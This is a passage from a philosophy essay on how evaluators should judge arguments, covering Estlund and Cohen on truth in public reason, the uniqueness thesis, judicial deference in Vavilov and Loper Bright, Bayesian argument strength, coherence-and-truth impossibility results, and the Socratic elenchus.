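Estlund nevertheless thinks that Rawls's view needs one truth. Rawls's rule is that nobody may use a premise to justify political power unless all reasonable citizens could accept it. The rule is itself such a premise, so it has to pass its own test. A version that replaced "reasonable citizens" with "redheads" would fail, because many redheads would find it absurd. But every member of the Branch Davidians, a religious sect, might believe that a premise should count only if all Branch Davidians could accept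 it, whatever anyone else thought. A rule giving them that authority would then pass its own test, just as Rawls's does.

Estlund calls such groups insular, and there could be any number of them. Each group's rule passes its own test, so passing can't show which group has the authority. Defenders of Rawls have to say their rule is true and the sect's is false. They can then leave open the truth of every other premise their rule admits.

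The argument applies to rubrics too. Suppose a rubric tells judges to credit any premise that informed, undecided people could accept. Its author can't defend that choice just by saying that such people like the rubric, because the sect could say that its members like theirs. The author has to claim that informed, undecided people are the right audience. So even evaluators who decline to judge whether a conclusion is true have to claim that their standard is right.

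Estlund also explains how people can properly argue from premises they don't believe. Opposing lawyers stipulate facts and reason from them. An official who doubts that smoking causes cancer can still justify a regulation on the ground that it does, if a higher rule allows officials to rely on the findings of the US Food and Drug Administration. If that rule is correct, it authorises the premise whether or not the premise is true.

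Joshua Cohen, in "Truth and Public Reason" (2009), argued that Rawls had given up more than he needed to. People who deliberate make assertions and form beliefs, and to believe something is to believe that it is true. Cohen therefore proposed a thin concept of truth for public use, and Siscoe and Schaefer summarise it in four platitudes:

- To believe, assert or judge something is to believe, assert or judge it to be true.
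- True beliefs present things as they are.
- A belief can be justified without being true.
- Truth matters in a way that is distinct from justification.

Philosophers with rival theories of truth can accept all four. The last two are the most useful to evaluators, who need them to say that a writer reasoned well but was still wrong, and that the mistake matters.

Siscoe and Schaefer object that some perfectly cooperative citizens think political statements are neither true nor false, and so could not accept even this much. Estlund answers that he needs truth only in a minimal sense, in which "murder is wrong" is true if and only if murder is wrong. Anyone willing to say that murder is wrong can accept that. Siscoe and Schaefer think even this minimal sense causes trouble for Rawls, and that he did better to say nothing about truth. They may be right that a state shouldn't make a concept of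 truth a condition of reasonable citizenship. An evaluator has less reason to be cautious, because they can mark an essay without agreeing with its writer about what truth is.

### Can both sides be reasonable on the same evidence?

Rawls said that citizens hold many reasonable doctrines, "not all of which can be true". But citizens have lived different lives, so they have different evidence. It is harder to say whether two people with the same evidence could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

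Richard Feldman argued in "Reasonable Religious Disagreements" (2007) that two people with the same evidence cannot reasonably disagree. His uniqueness thesis is that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment. He imagines a detective who has strong and equal evidence against two suspects, Lefty and Righty, and knows that only one of them is guilty. The detective should suspend judgment. If two detectives share this evidence and accuse different men, both have gone beyond it.

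Roger White gave the best-known argument for uniqueness in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). Suppose the evidence at a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could weigh the evidence carefully or take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either way she would end up with a belief that the evidence permits, so weighing the evidence seems no better than the pill as a way to find the truth. But it obviously is better, so White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

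Permissivists hold that some evidence allows more than one reasonable attitude. They often point to hard cases that divide a careful jury, where it seems harsh to call either side unreasonable. Defenders of uniqueness, who deny this, can answer that somebody on the jury has made a small, forgivable mistake. The stronger permissivist argument is about standards. Two scientists with the same data may choose different theories because one cares more about simplicity and the other about close fit, and there may be no neutral way to show that either has the balance wrong.

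Miriam Schoenfield used standards to answer White in "Permission to Believe" (2014). A juror who trusts her own standards expects them to lead her to the truth more often than a random pill would, so she has a good reason to weigh the evidence, even if she admits that someone with different standards could reasonably disagree. This answers the objection about the pill, but if she admits that the other standards are just as reasonable, she still has to explain why she trusts hers more. The real reason may be that she grew up with them.

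Another permissivist argument starts from William James's remark that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims conflict. A bold person might believe a claim that is 70 percent likely, while a cautious one waits for 95 percent. Perhaps neither is making a mistake. But this shows only that a believer and an agnostic can both be reasonable, not that someone could reasonably believe the opposite, which is only 30 percent likely.

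Suppose an evaluator gives nine out of ten both to an essay for legalising surrogacy and to an essay against it. For a permissivist, both marks can mean that a careful person could believe the conclusion on the available evidence. If uniqueness is true, they can't both mean that, but they could still mean that each essay's reasons strongly support its conclusion. The detective's file, for example, contains a strong argument against Lefty and a strong argument against Righty, and each leaves out half of the file.

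But a reasonableness score also depends on how well an argument meets objections, and the evidence against Righty is a serious objection to the case against Lefty. If neither argument can meet the objection raised by the other, both should lose marks. Someone who accepts uniqueness should therefore be suspicious of two very high marks for directly opposed conclusions. Two essays might both deserve such marks if their conclusions were more modest, for example that the case for legalisation is stronger than opponents admit, and that the case against it is stronger than supporters admit. An evaluator who treats the marks as probabilities has even less freedom, because a claim and its denial can't both be 90 percent likely.

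Uniqueness is also stricter for the evaluator than for the writers. The two writers may never have seen each other's evidence, so both may have been reasonable to believe what they did. The evaluator has read both essays. She can still praise both writers, but if uniqueness is true, she can't say that both conclusions are reasonable for her to believe now.

White's argument seems strong against the claim that the same evidence can equally support opposite beliefs, but much weaker against the claim that evidence can leave some leeway between believing and doubting. Philosophers still disagree about both claims. An evaluator can work despite that uncertainty if the instructions specify whether a high mark means "well argued from these reasons" or "reasonable to believe, all things considered".

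### Judges reviewing officials in Canada and the United States

Courts face a practical version of the same problem. When someone challenges an official's decision, a judge has to ask either whether the official was right or only whether the official was reasonable. The highest courts of Canada and the United States apply different tests to a large class of legal questions.

Alexander Vavilov's parents were Russian spies living in Toronto as Canadians, under assumed names, when they had him in 1994. He grew up without knowing they were spies. The United States arrested them in 2010. Canada gave him a certificate of citizenship in 2013, and the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled it the next year. Most people born in Canada are citizens, but Parliament made an exception for children of a diplomat "or other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". The Registrar concluded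 that his parents were employees or representatives of Russia.

In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed with a lower court that the Registrar's decision was unreasonable. The majority also restated how judges should review officials' decisions. Judges should start by presuming that the standard is reasonableness. Under that standard, they should read the official's reasons and consider whether the reasoning and the result are reasonable, without asking what they would have decided themselves or looking for the correct answer.

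The *Vavilov* majority also gave judges more specific instructions than the earlier test had. In *Dunsmuir* (2008), the same court had asked whether a result fell "within a range of possible, acceptable outcomes" (quoted by the law firm Torys in *SCC re-rewrites the standard of review*, 2019). The *Vavilov* majority told judges not to try to work out that range and instead described two kinds of serious flaw.

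One flaw in an official's decision is a failure of internal logic. The conclusion may not follow from the analysis, the reasons may contain a clear fallacy, or a reader may be unable to follow them on a critical point. Judges shouldn't go on a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error", but they must be able to trace the reasoning without finding a fatal gap. The other is a failure to respect the facts and the law. The official may have ignored important evidence, the wording of the statute, the parties' arguments, earlier decisions, or the effect on the person concerned. Informal logicians would recognise most of this, since it covers whether the premises are acceptable, whether they support the conclusion, and whether objections are answered.

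The Registrar's reasoning was internally consistent, but she had not justified her reading of the exception in light of the rest of the section, the relevant treaties, earlier court decisions or the consequences for people like Vavilov. The majority held that she could not reasonably apply the exception to the children of people without diplomatic privileges and immunities. The legal constraints were so tight here that only one answer was reasonable.

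A judge could also use the standard to reach a preferred result. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, Justices Abella and Karakatsanis wanted more deference to officials and objected that judges could now too easily replace an expert's decision with their own. A judge who disagrees with an official can usually find something the official neglected, and an essay marker can do the same when she dislikes an essay's conclusion.

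The presumption has exceptions. Judges apply their own view of the law when the legislature has told them to, for example by creating a right of appeal to a court. They also do so on constitutional questions, on legal questions of central importance to the whole system, and on the boundaries between two administrative bodies, because the majority thought these questions needed a final and consistent answer. The majority was more willing to accept disagreement within a single tribunal, which it saw as a consequence of independent decision-making. Two panels could therefore read the same rule in opposite ways, and both decisions might survive review.

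For forty years, under the 1984 decision *Chevron*, U.S. judges had to accept an agency's "permissible" reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). According to the decision's official summary, the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use their own judgment on questions of law. Even when a statute is ambiguous, "there is a best reading all the same", so it makes no sense to call another reading permissible.

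According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024), the most important premise in the majority's reasoning is that every statute has a single best reading. This premise is about what a statute means, so it differs from the similar-sounding uniqueness thesis, which is about what a person may rationally believe. A statute could have one best reading even if two careful judges reasonably disagreed about which it was.

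The premise also doesn't settle who should look for the best reading, so the Court needed further arguments. It held that Congress had given the job to judges and that agencies have no special competence in resolving ambiguities. The government had argued that agencies know their subjects better. The Court answered that judges can still learn from an agency and should give its view more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time, so the agency's reading is now evidence for the judge to consider.

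The Court left deference in place elsewhere. Judges still review agencies' findings of fact and their policy choices deferentially, and Congress can still give an agency discretion. The main differences between the two countries are therefore narrower than the slogans suggest:

| Question | Canada after *Vavilov* | United States after *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agency's own statute mean? | Judges ask whether the official's reading was reasonable, unless an exception applies | Judges find the best reading themselves |
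| What does the constitution require? | Judges decide for themselves | Judges decide for themselves |
| What are the facts? | Judges defer | Judges defer |
| How should the agency use discretion that the legislature gave it? | Judges ask whether the decision was reasonable | Judges set the limits of the discretion and check the agency's reasoning within them |

Both courts also said they were following the legislature. The Canadian majority presumed that a legislature that creates a decision-maker wants that person to interpret the relevant law, with as little interference from judges as possible. The American majority rejected a similar presumption as a fiction, because many ambiguities are probably accidents. The Canadian judges could accept that the Registrar's question had a correct answer, since they disagreed with the Americans mainly about who should find such answers.

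### Who has to be right?

A reviewing court can limit itself to asking whether a decision was reasonable when someone else has already tried to answer the underlying question. The Registrar had to decide whether Vavilov was a citizen, so she could not just write that there were reasonable arguments on both sides. The judges could review only the reasonableness of her decision because she was responsible for deciding his citizenship, and because they could quash her decision if her reasons were bad.

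Deference is also safer where different answers can coexist for a while. Two tribunal panels that disagree about a minor rule will treat some people unequally, which is a real harm, but the legislature can amend the rule. But if two agencies each claim authority over the same pipeline and issue contradictory orders, the company can't obey both, so a court has to decide which agency is right.

Expertise is another reason to defer, but neither court treated it as enough on its own. The Canadian majority stopped using relative expertise to choose the standard of review, though judges may still consider it when applying the reasonableness standard. The American majority thought judges should pay attention to an agency's view because of its expertise, but should make the final decision about the law themselves.

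A teacher who marks essays on surrogacy can leave it to voters and legislators to decide whether the conclusions are right, and they won't consult her marks when they do. A ministry that chose its surrogacy policy by picking the essay with the highest reasonableness score would have to decide for itself whether that essay's conclusion was right, and would be answerable for the result.

In Estlund's smoking example, the official doesn't believe the agency's finding but can rely on it because the agency is supposed to have examined the evidence and reached its own conclusion. If the agency had asked only whether a reasonable person could think that smoking causes cancer, the official would be regulating even though nobody had decided whether it does.

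## Do strong reasons and coherence make a conclusion more likely?

A ministry that bases its surrogacy policy on the essay with the highest mark hopes that a high mark makes the essay's conclusion more likely to be right. An essay can earn a high mark because its reasons are strong or because its claims fit together well, and probability theory treats these two merits very differently.

### How far a reason should move belief

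Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the amount by which new evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, because it is four times as likely to be true as false. The rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

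The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have used this framework to explain why some supposed fallacies are good arguments. One is the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is true because nobody has shown otherwise. It has counted as a fallacy since John Locke, but Bayindir and others at Cardiff University pointed out that scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argued that the textbook examples are merely weak. *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) extended the point to circular and slippery-slope arguments. It matched each supposed fallacy with widely accepted arguments of the same structure, and concluded that the bad examples fail because of their content, not their form.

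A standard example of a bad argument is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. If ghosts exist, nobody can have proved that they don't, so the premise has a probability of 1. If they don't exist, the premise is still very likely, because it is hard to imagine what such a proof would look like. If we put that probability at 0.99, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, so the argument barely raises the probability that ghosts exist. The argument that a drug is safe because large trials found no harm has the same form but can be much stronger. The trials might have a 0.95 chance of finding no harm if the drug is safe and only a 0.05 chance if it is dangerous, which gives a ratio of 19.

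We can therefore define an argument's strength as the likelihood ratio of its premises, which measures how much they should change our confidence in the conclusion. If we instead defined strength as how probable the conclusion is after we hear the argument, a firm believer in ghosts would have to call the ghost argument strong.

Some of the informal logicians' criteria have close counterparts here. A premise is relevant to a conclusion if its ratio is above 1. Premises are sufficient if they make the conclusion probable enough to accept, which depends on how probable the reader thought it was beforehand. Evidence with a ratio of 10 raises a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.91, but from 0.01 to only 0.09. An evaluator's judgment of sufficiency therefore also reflects how plausible the conclusion already seemed, even if she doesn't intend it to.

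*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn, 2006) recommended the approach to informal logicians, who had long been suspicious of formal methods. Their suspicion was partly justified, because the numbers needed are often hard to obtain, even though the arithmetic is easy.

### Putting numbers on a failed search

The old case for the 3SUM hypothesis was also an argument from ignorance. Nobody had found a substantially faster algorithm, so there probably wasn't one. If no such algorithm exists, the probability that the search would fail is 1. Suppose that probability is 0.4 if one does exist. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5.

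An evaluator who starts at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 2.5 to 1, or 0.71. A colleague who starts at 0.8, or 4 to 1, should move to 10 to 1, or 0.91. They can agree on how strong the argument is and still disagree about how likely its conclusion about 3SUM is.

The ratio is calculated as if the premise were true, so a reader who doubts the premise should adjust their probability less. Suppose the first evaluator is only 80 percent sure that the search has failed, because someone may have posted a solution she hasn't seen. If the search failed, her probability for the hypothesis is 0.71, and if it succeeded, the hypothesis is false. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.57. An evaluator therefore has to consider both how strong the argument is and whether its premises are acceptable.

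The weak point of the calculation is the 0.4, which nobody measured. Someone who thinks that experts would almost certainly have found a fast algorithm might say 0.1, and someone who thinks they had barely begun to look might say 0.9:

| Chance that the search fails even though a fast algorithm exists | Likelihood ratio | Reader who starts at 0.5 | Reader who starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
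| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

A reader with no initial opinion who chooses 0.1 ends up exactly as confident as a reader who began at 0.8 and chose 0.4. Here the evaluators disagree about the argument too, although they were supposed to be able to agree on it while disagreeing about the conclusion.

More evidence about the search might not settle this, because the 0.4 may depend on other opinions. Suppose the search would have missed a fast algorithm with probability 0.1 if the algorithm used familiar techniques, and 0.7 if it depended on an unexpected trick. If both kinds are equally likely, the average is 0.4. But a mathematician who thinks that any fast algorithm would very probably (0.9) need an unexpected trick gets 0.64, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. Her ratio is different, even though the failed search is the same, because she had different expectations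 about algorithms before she looked at it.

The method works best when a definite prediction follows from the conclusion being false. For example, a laboratory can measure how often a medical test comes out positive in healthy people, and everyone can then use that figure. But a conclusion can usually be false in many ways, and readers have to decide how much weight each deserves.

Moral questions are harder still, because people's moral views can affect how strong they judge an argument to be. Suppose an essay against legalising surrogacy reports a survey in which many surrogate mothers regretted their decision. A reader who thinks the women's welfare decides the matter will find that result much more likely if legalisation is wrong than if it is right. Another reader thinks adults have a right to make choices they may regret, so she expects the same amount of regret either way, and for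 her the ratio is 1.

Strict probability theory also gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 and every mathematical falsehood a probability of 0. An ideal reasoner would never have assigned a probability of 0.5 to a claim about 3SUM, so these numbers can only describe the beliefs of people who haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know. This is a gap in the theory, but mathematicians still bet on conjectures.

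Reporting such a ratio to two decimal places would be a mistake, but it is still useful to ask how surprising the premises would be if the conclusion were false. To answer, an evaluator has to imagine the opposing case, which quickly reveals the weakness of arguments like the one about ghosts. If two evaluators give very different answers, they can at least find out which assumption they disagree about.

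### The detective and the twin

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two old objections to this view. A set of beliefs could fit together perfectly without any contact with the world, and two incompatible sets could fit together equally well. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience.

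Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a more mathematical objection in "What Price Coherence?" (1994). Merricks (1995), in "On Behalf of the Coherentist", quotes their story about a detective investigating a Mr Dunnit for murder. Dunnit had a motive, and several credible witnesses say they saw him do it. But another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom that witness mistook for him. Once the detective adds the twin to her beliefs, they fit together much better. Yet the larger set is less likely to be entirely true, because it contains one more claim that could be false.

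Suppose the detective is certain about the motive and about what the witnesses said. Neighbours have mentioned a brother, so she initially gives the story about the twin a probability of 0.25. She puts the probability that Dunnit is guilty at 0.9 if the story is true and 0.5 if it is false. The overall probability of his guilt is then 0.6 (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5). The probability that he is guilty *and* the twin story is true is about 0.23 (0.25 × 0.9), so the account with the twin is less than half as probable as the claim that he is guilty, even though it is more coherent.

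Merricks accepts the mathematics but thinks Klein and Warfield should have measured how likely each belief is to be true, not how likely the whole set is to be free of falsehoods. Anyone who mainly wanted a set with no falsehoods would do best to believe almost nothing. If the detective accepts the twin story, her probability for Dunnit's guilt rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and none of her other original beliefs becomes less likely.

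In 2002, Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson argued instead that the probability of the detective's larger set of beliefs should take into account the evidence that led her to add the twin. Suppose that evidence raises the probability of the twin story to 0.9. The whole account, including the twin, now has a probability of 0.81, compared with 0.6 for the smaller account before she investigated. The smaller account has also risen, to 0.86, since part of a story can't be less probable than the whole. Her beliefs have become both more coherent and more probable.

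The replies succeed, but only if the twin is real or there is at least evidence for him. A writer who needs to explain away an awkward witness can invent a twin without any evidence. The text then becomes more coherent, as the detective's beliefs did, but the probability that the whole account is true falls from 0.6 to 0.23.

### When witnesses agree

The best argument that coherence makes a conclusion more likely comes from agreement among witnesses. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their story can become practically certain, even though nobody would believe any of them alone. He thought memories could support one another in the same way.

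Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Each witness has a 0.8 probability of testifying to the claim if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so each testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4. One witness raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. A second independent witness multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64. The two testimonies together make the claim more likely than not, though neither would alone.

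If the second witness simply repeats whatever the first one said, he will testify to the claim whether or not it is true. His ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 0.31. The two statements agree perfectly in both cases:

| Testimony | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One witness | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| Two witnesses, the second always copying the first | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
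| Two witnesses, the second copying half the time | 6 to 9 | 0.40 |
| Two independent witnesses | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |

Lewis understood this condition well. Liars would otherwise serve the truth, he wrote, whenever they "fudged their stories into agreement".

Witnesses are "independent" here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one said doesn't help us predict what the other will say. Olsson (2002) explains this at length in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* Independent witnesses' statements can still be related. The first witness's testimony raises the chance that the second will testify to the claim from 0.26 to 0.38, because it makes the claim itself more likely. Honest witnesses who have never met will tend to agree because they saw the same event.

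Lewis also thought each witness must have at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish their story even if none of them had any credibility to begin with. BonJour was wrong in the standard probabilistic model, because a witness whose testimony is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 any number of times leaves them unchanged. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 and Olsson later proved a more general version, though Huemer has since come to doubt that the model captures what BonJour meant by independence and lack of credibility.

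The calculation has no separate term for coherence. In a simple model of this kind, which Shogenji considers in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, the prior probability and each item's own relation to the hypothesis completely determine the result. The probability reaches 0.64 with two agreeing witnesses because each one is evidence for the claim, and their agreement doesn't count as further evidence.

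### The impossibility results

Perhaps a better definition of coherence could restore the link with truth. One definition measures the overlap between two claims by dividing the probability that both are true by the probability that at least one is. It equals 1 whenever the claims are equivalent. Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that both are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which gives a higher value the more specific the claim people agree on. Two witnesses who both say "Steve did it" therefore score higher than two who both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", while both pairs score 1 on the overlap measure.

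Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology* that no definition could do the job. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a short version of the proof. They assume that independent witnesses, all equally and partly reliable, each report a different claim. They then show that four attractive principles can't all be true:

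- Coherence applies to sets of claims of any size.
- Any two sets can be ranked by coherence.
- The ranking depends only on how probable the various combinations of true and false claims are.
- Other things being equal, a more coherent set is more likely to be true.

The proof compares two sets of three claims. Before anyone testifies, both sets have the same small chance of being entirely true, but they differ in how they are likely to go wrong:

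| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| **All true, after reports with a likelihood ratio of 10 each** | **0.61** | **0.65** |
| **All true, after reports with a likelihood ratio of 2 each** | **0.17** | **0.15** |

With good witnesses, each false claim makes the full set of reports ten times less likely. The only serious alternative to all the claims being true is then that exactly one is false. That is more likely in Set A, so Set B is more likely to be entirely true. With poor witnesses, each false claim only halves the likelihood of the reports. Set B's large chance of containing two false claims then matters much more, and Set A is more likely to be entirely true.

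A coherence measure doesn't account for the witnesses' reliability, so it has to rank the sets the same way in both situations. Ranking A higher is wrong when the witnesses are more reliable, and ranking B higher is wrong when they are less reliable. For sets of two claims, Bovens and Hartmann found that the existing measures avoid this problem as long as the prior probability of the whole set is held fixed. With three or more claims, the problem remains even then.

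Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proved a different result for the simplest possible case, in which two independent witnesses say exactly the same thing. Each witness is either completely reliable or just guessing, and nobody knows which. Let *h* be the prior probability of what they say and *r* the probability that a given witness is reliable. A guessing witness makes the statement with probability *h*. After both have spoken, the probability that the statement is true is:

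*(h + r(1 − h))² ÷ (h + r²(1 − h))*

Suppose both witnesses name Steve. One town has ten equally likely suspects, and another has three. If each witness has only a 5 percent chance of being reliable, the probability that Steve is guilty is 0.21 in the first town and 0.40 in the second. It is higher in the second because he was a likelier suspect there to begin with. But if each witness has a 50 percent chance of being reliable, the probability is 0.93 in the first town and 0.89 in the second. Two witnesses who were guessing would be less likely to pick the same name from ten suspects than from three, so their agreement is stronger evidence in the first town.

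Shogenji's measure gives the first town a coherence of 10 and the second a coherence of 3. This ranking is right when the witnesses are fairly trustworthy and wrong when they aren't. A measure that reversed the scores would make the opposite mistake. The overlap measure avoids both mistakes by giving each town a 1, but then it can't be used to compare them. Olsson proved that if a coherence measure depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses say, and it distinguishes between cases like these at all, then for some level of reliability it will rank a less probable story above a more probable one.

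### Can coherence be rescued?

Bovens and Hartmann would give up the principle that any two sets can be ranked. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they propose that one set is at least as coherent as another only if it boosts our confidence at least as much at every level of reliability, with each boost measured as a share of the greatest boost possible. This test can't rank sets A and B, which seems right, since it is hard to say intuitively which is more coherent. Olsson thought they had given up the principle too soon and could have tried calling such sets equally coherent. The difference hardly matters to an evaluator, because either way she gets no guidance about which set to believe.

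Other critics would hold more factors equal. Olsson let the prior probability vary between the two towns, and someone could object that the more coherent story should only have to be more probable when both stories start out equally probable. Bovens and Hartmann held the prior fixed, so this objection doesn't apply to their result. Critics could fix further features until the counterexamples disappear, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the link between coherence and truth might then hold simply by definition.

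Coherentists can also reject the probabilistic framework. The philosopher Paul Thagard measures coherence mainly by how well claims explain one another, and Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that the impossibility theorems matter less to theories of knowledge than people have supposed. Olsson doubts that changing the framework would help. He thinks the content of a set of reports doesn't determine how likely the set is to be true, and that an explanatory theory faces the same problem. I find this persuasive even without a theorem, because in the detective's case an invented twin explains the alibi exactly as well as a real one.

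A more modest reply is that coherence can be a useful rule of thumb even if it isn't a reliable measure. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more coherent set of claims was usually also the more probable one, by almost every established measure of coherence. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably our best guide when more direct evidence is unavailable. Olsson and Stefan Schubert suggested in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* that agreement may be better evidence that the sources are reliable than that their story is true. Schubert later proved that no coherence measure indicates reliability in every case either.

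These replies make it reasonable to pay attention when independent sources agree, but they are much less useful to an evaluator judging a single essay.

### One author is one witness

Both impossibility results assume favourable conditions, in which the reports are independent and each has some credibility of its own. The claims in an essay are rarely independent, because one person chose them all and cut or changed the ones that didn't fit. Agreement among such claims is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

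Such coherence is only weak evidence that a conclusion is true. Suppose a competent writer produces a coherent essay 95 percent of the time when defending a true conclusion and 90 percent of the time when defending a false one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which would raise a reader's probability that the conclusion is true from 0.5 to 0.51. The ratio gets closer to 1 as the writer gets better. Several essays by the same author, or several answers from the same language model, are not independent evidence just because they are separate texts.

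Incoherence is more informative than coherence, because a contradiction means that at least one claim is false. The conclusion may still be true, and may not even depend on the false claim. But the evaluator has found a definite fault in the argument, whereas if she finds no contradictions, she learns only that the writer was careful.

Claims that explain away difficulties need particular attention. A writer defending surrogacy might say that the women in the survey regretted their decision because relatives had pushed them into it, rather than because of surrogacy itself. This makes the essay more coherent, just as the twin did for the detective's beliefs. The explanation deserves credit if the writer cites interviews in which the women describe that pressure. If all it does is protect the conclusion, it is one more claim that could be false, and an opponent could protect the opposite conclusion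 with an equally convenient explanation.

An essay can still contain independent evidence if it draws on independent sources. Two surveys by separate teams can support a claim as two witnesses do, but the evaluator has to check that the surveys themselves are independent. Three newspaper reports based on one press release count as one source. An evaluator can multiply the likelihood ratios of an essay's reasons only if someone who already knew whether the conclusion was true would learn nothing about any one reason from the others. Five reasons that all rest on the same survey don't meet this condition, however different they sound.

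Even independent sources can mislead if the author has selected which ones to quote. Suppose four equally good witnesses saw the same event, and two affirm the claim while two deny it. Each denial has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, so the four statements cancel out and the probability returns to 0.1. An essay that quotes only the two who affirm the claim will seem to justify 0.64. Nothing in the essay is false, and its sources are independent and agree completely, so the evaluator has to ask whether there were other witnesses to discover the problem.

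## What can an evaluator learn by questioning an argument?

An evaluator who suspects that an essay has left out a witness has to ask about something that isn't on the page, because rereading the essay can't confirm the omission. Philosophers have questioned arguments this way since Socrates, and since 2023 researchers have tried to turn the philosophers' methods into instructions for language models.

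### Socrates and the borrowed weapon

Scholars call the questioning in Plato's early dialogues the elenchus. Fiore (2020), in *Honesty, Shame, Courage*, translates the Greek word as refutation or cross-examination. Plato's *Republic* opens with a short example, which Boghossian, in *How Socratic Pedagogy Works*, offers to teachers as a model:

1. An old man named Cephalus proposes a thesis, that justice is paying one's debts.
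2. Socrates draws out further admissions. Suppose a friend lends you a weapon, goes mad and demands it back. Cephalus agrees that it would not be just to return it, and accepts, at least tacitly, that you owe it to him.
3. The admissions contradict the thesis. If justice is paying one's debts, then returning the weapon would be just.
4. Socrates concludes that the thesis is wrong.

Cephalus's thesis was consistent on its own, so a reader checking it for contradictions would have found none. A contradiction appeared only when Socrates got Cephalus to accept further claims. Writers remove the contradictions they notice, so questioning can uncover faults that a careful reading would miss.

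### Which belief has to go?

Gregory Vlastos, a historian of ancient philosophy, pointed out in "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983) that Socrates' conclusion doesn't follow. A contradiction shows that at least one of the beliefs is false, but not which one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* adds that all of them could be false. Three claims can be true or false in eight combinations, and a contradiction among them rules out only the combination in which all three are true.

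Cephalus could have kept his definition and denied that he owed the weapon. His son Polemarchus does roughly that a moment later, when he says that friends owe each other good, so handing a friend something that will harm him doesn't count as paying a debt.

*The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003), a doctoral dissertation, therefore takes the central question to be what justifies the further admissions. A contradiction is strong evidence against a thesis only if the admissions are much more secure than the thesis. Suppose Cephalus gives his definition a probability of 0.5 and each of the two admissions 0.95, and treats the three as independent. When he sees that they can't all be true, the probability of the definition should fall to 0.09, but that of each admission only to 0.91. If he had given each admission a probability of 0.5 too, all three would fall to 0.43, and he would have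 no more reason to reject the definition than either admission.

### Vlastos's solution, and Davidson's

Vlastos thought that Socrates relied on something stronger. *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* explains that Socrates exposes an inconsistency and then rejects the belief he disagrees with, which makes sense only if consistency is a guide to truth. But a person's beliefs could apparently be consistent and still partly false.

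Vlastos answered that Socrates assumed this could never happen in ethics. Socrates assumed that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it, so enough questioning could always expose the falsehood. Vlastos added the assumption that Socrates' own moral beliefs, after years of such testing, were consistent. If any of them had been false, he would also have had true beliefs contradicting it, and his beliefs would have been inconsistent. So all of them were true, and any thesis that conflicted with them had to be false.

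The reasoning is valid, but both assumptions are doubtful. Socrates could not list all his beliefs and check them, so the fact that they survived many conversations was at best good evidence that they were consistent. The assumption about false moral beliefs is even bolder, since it implies that no fanatic could have consistent beliefs.

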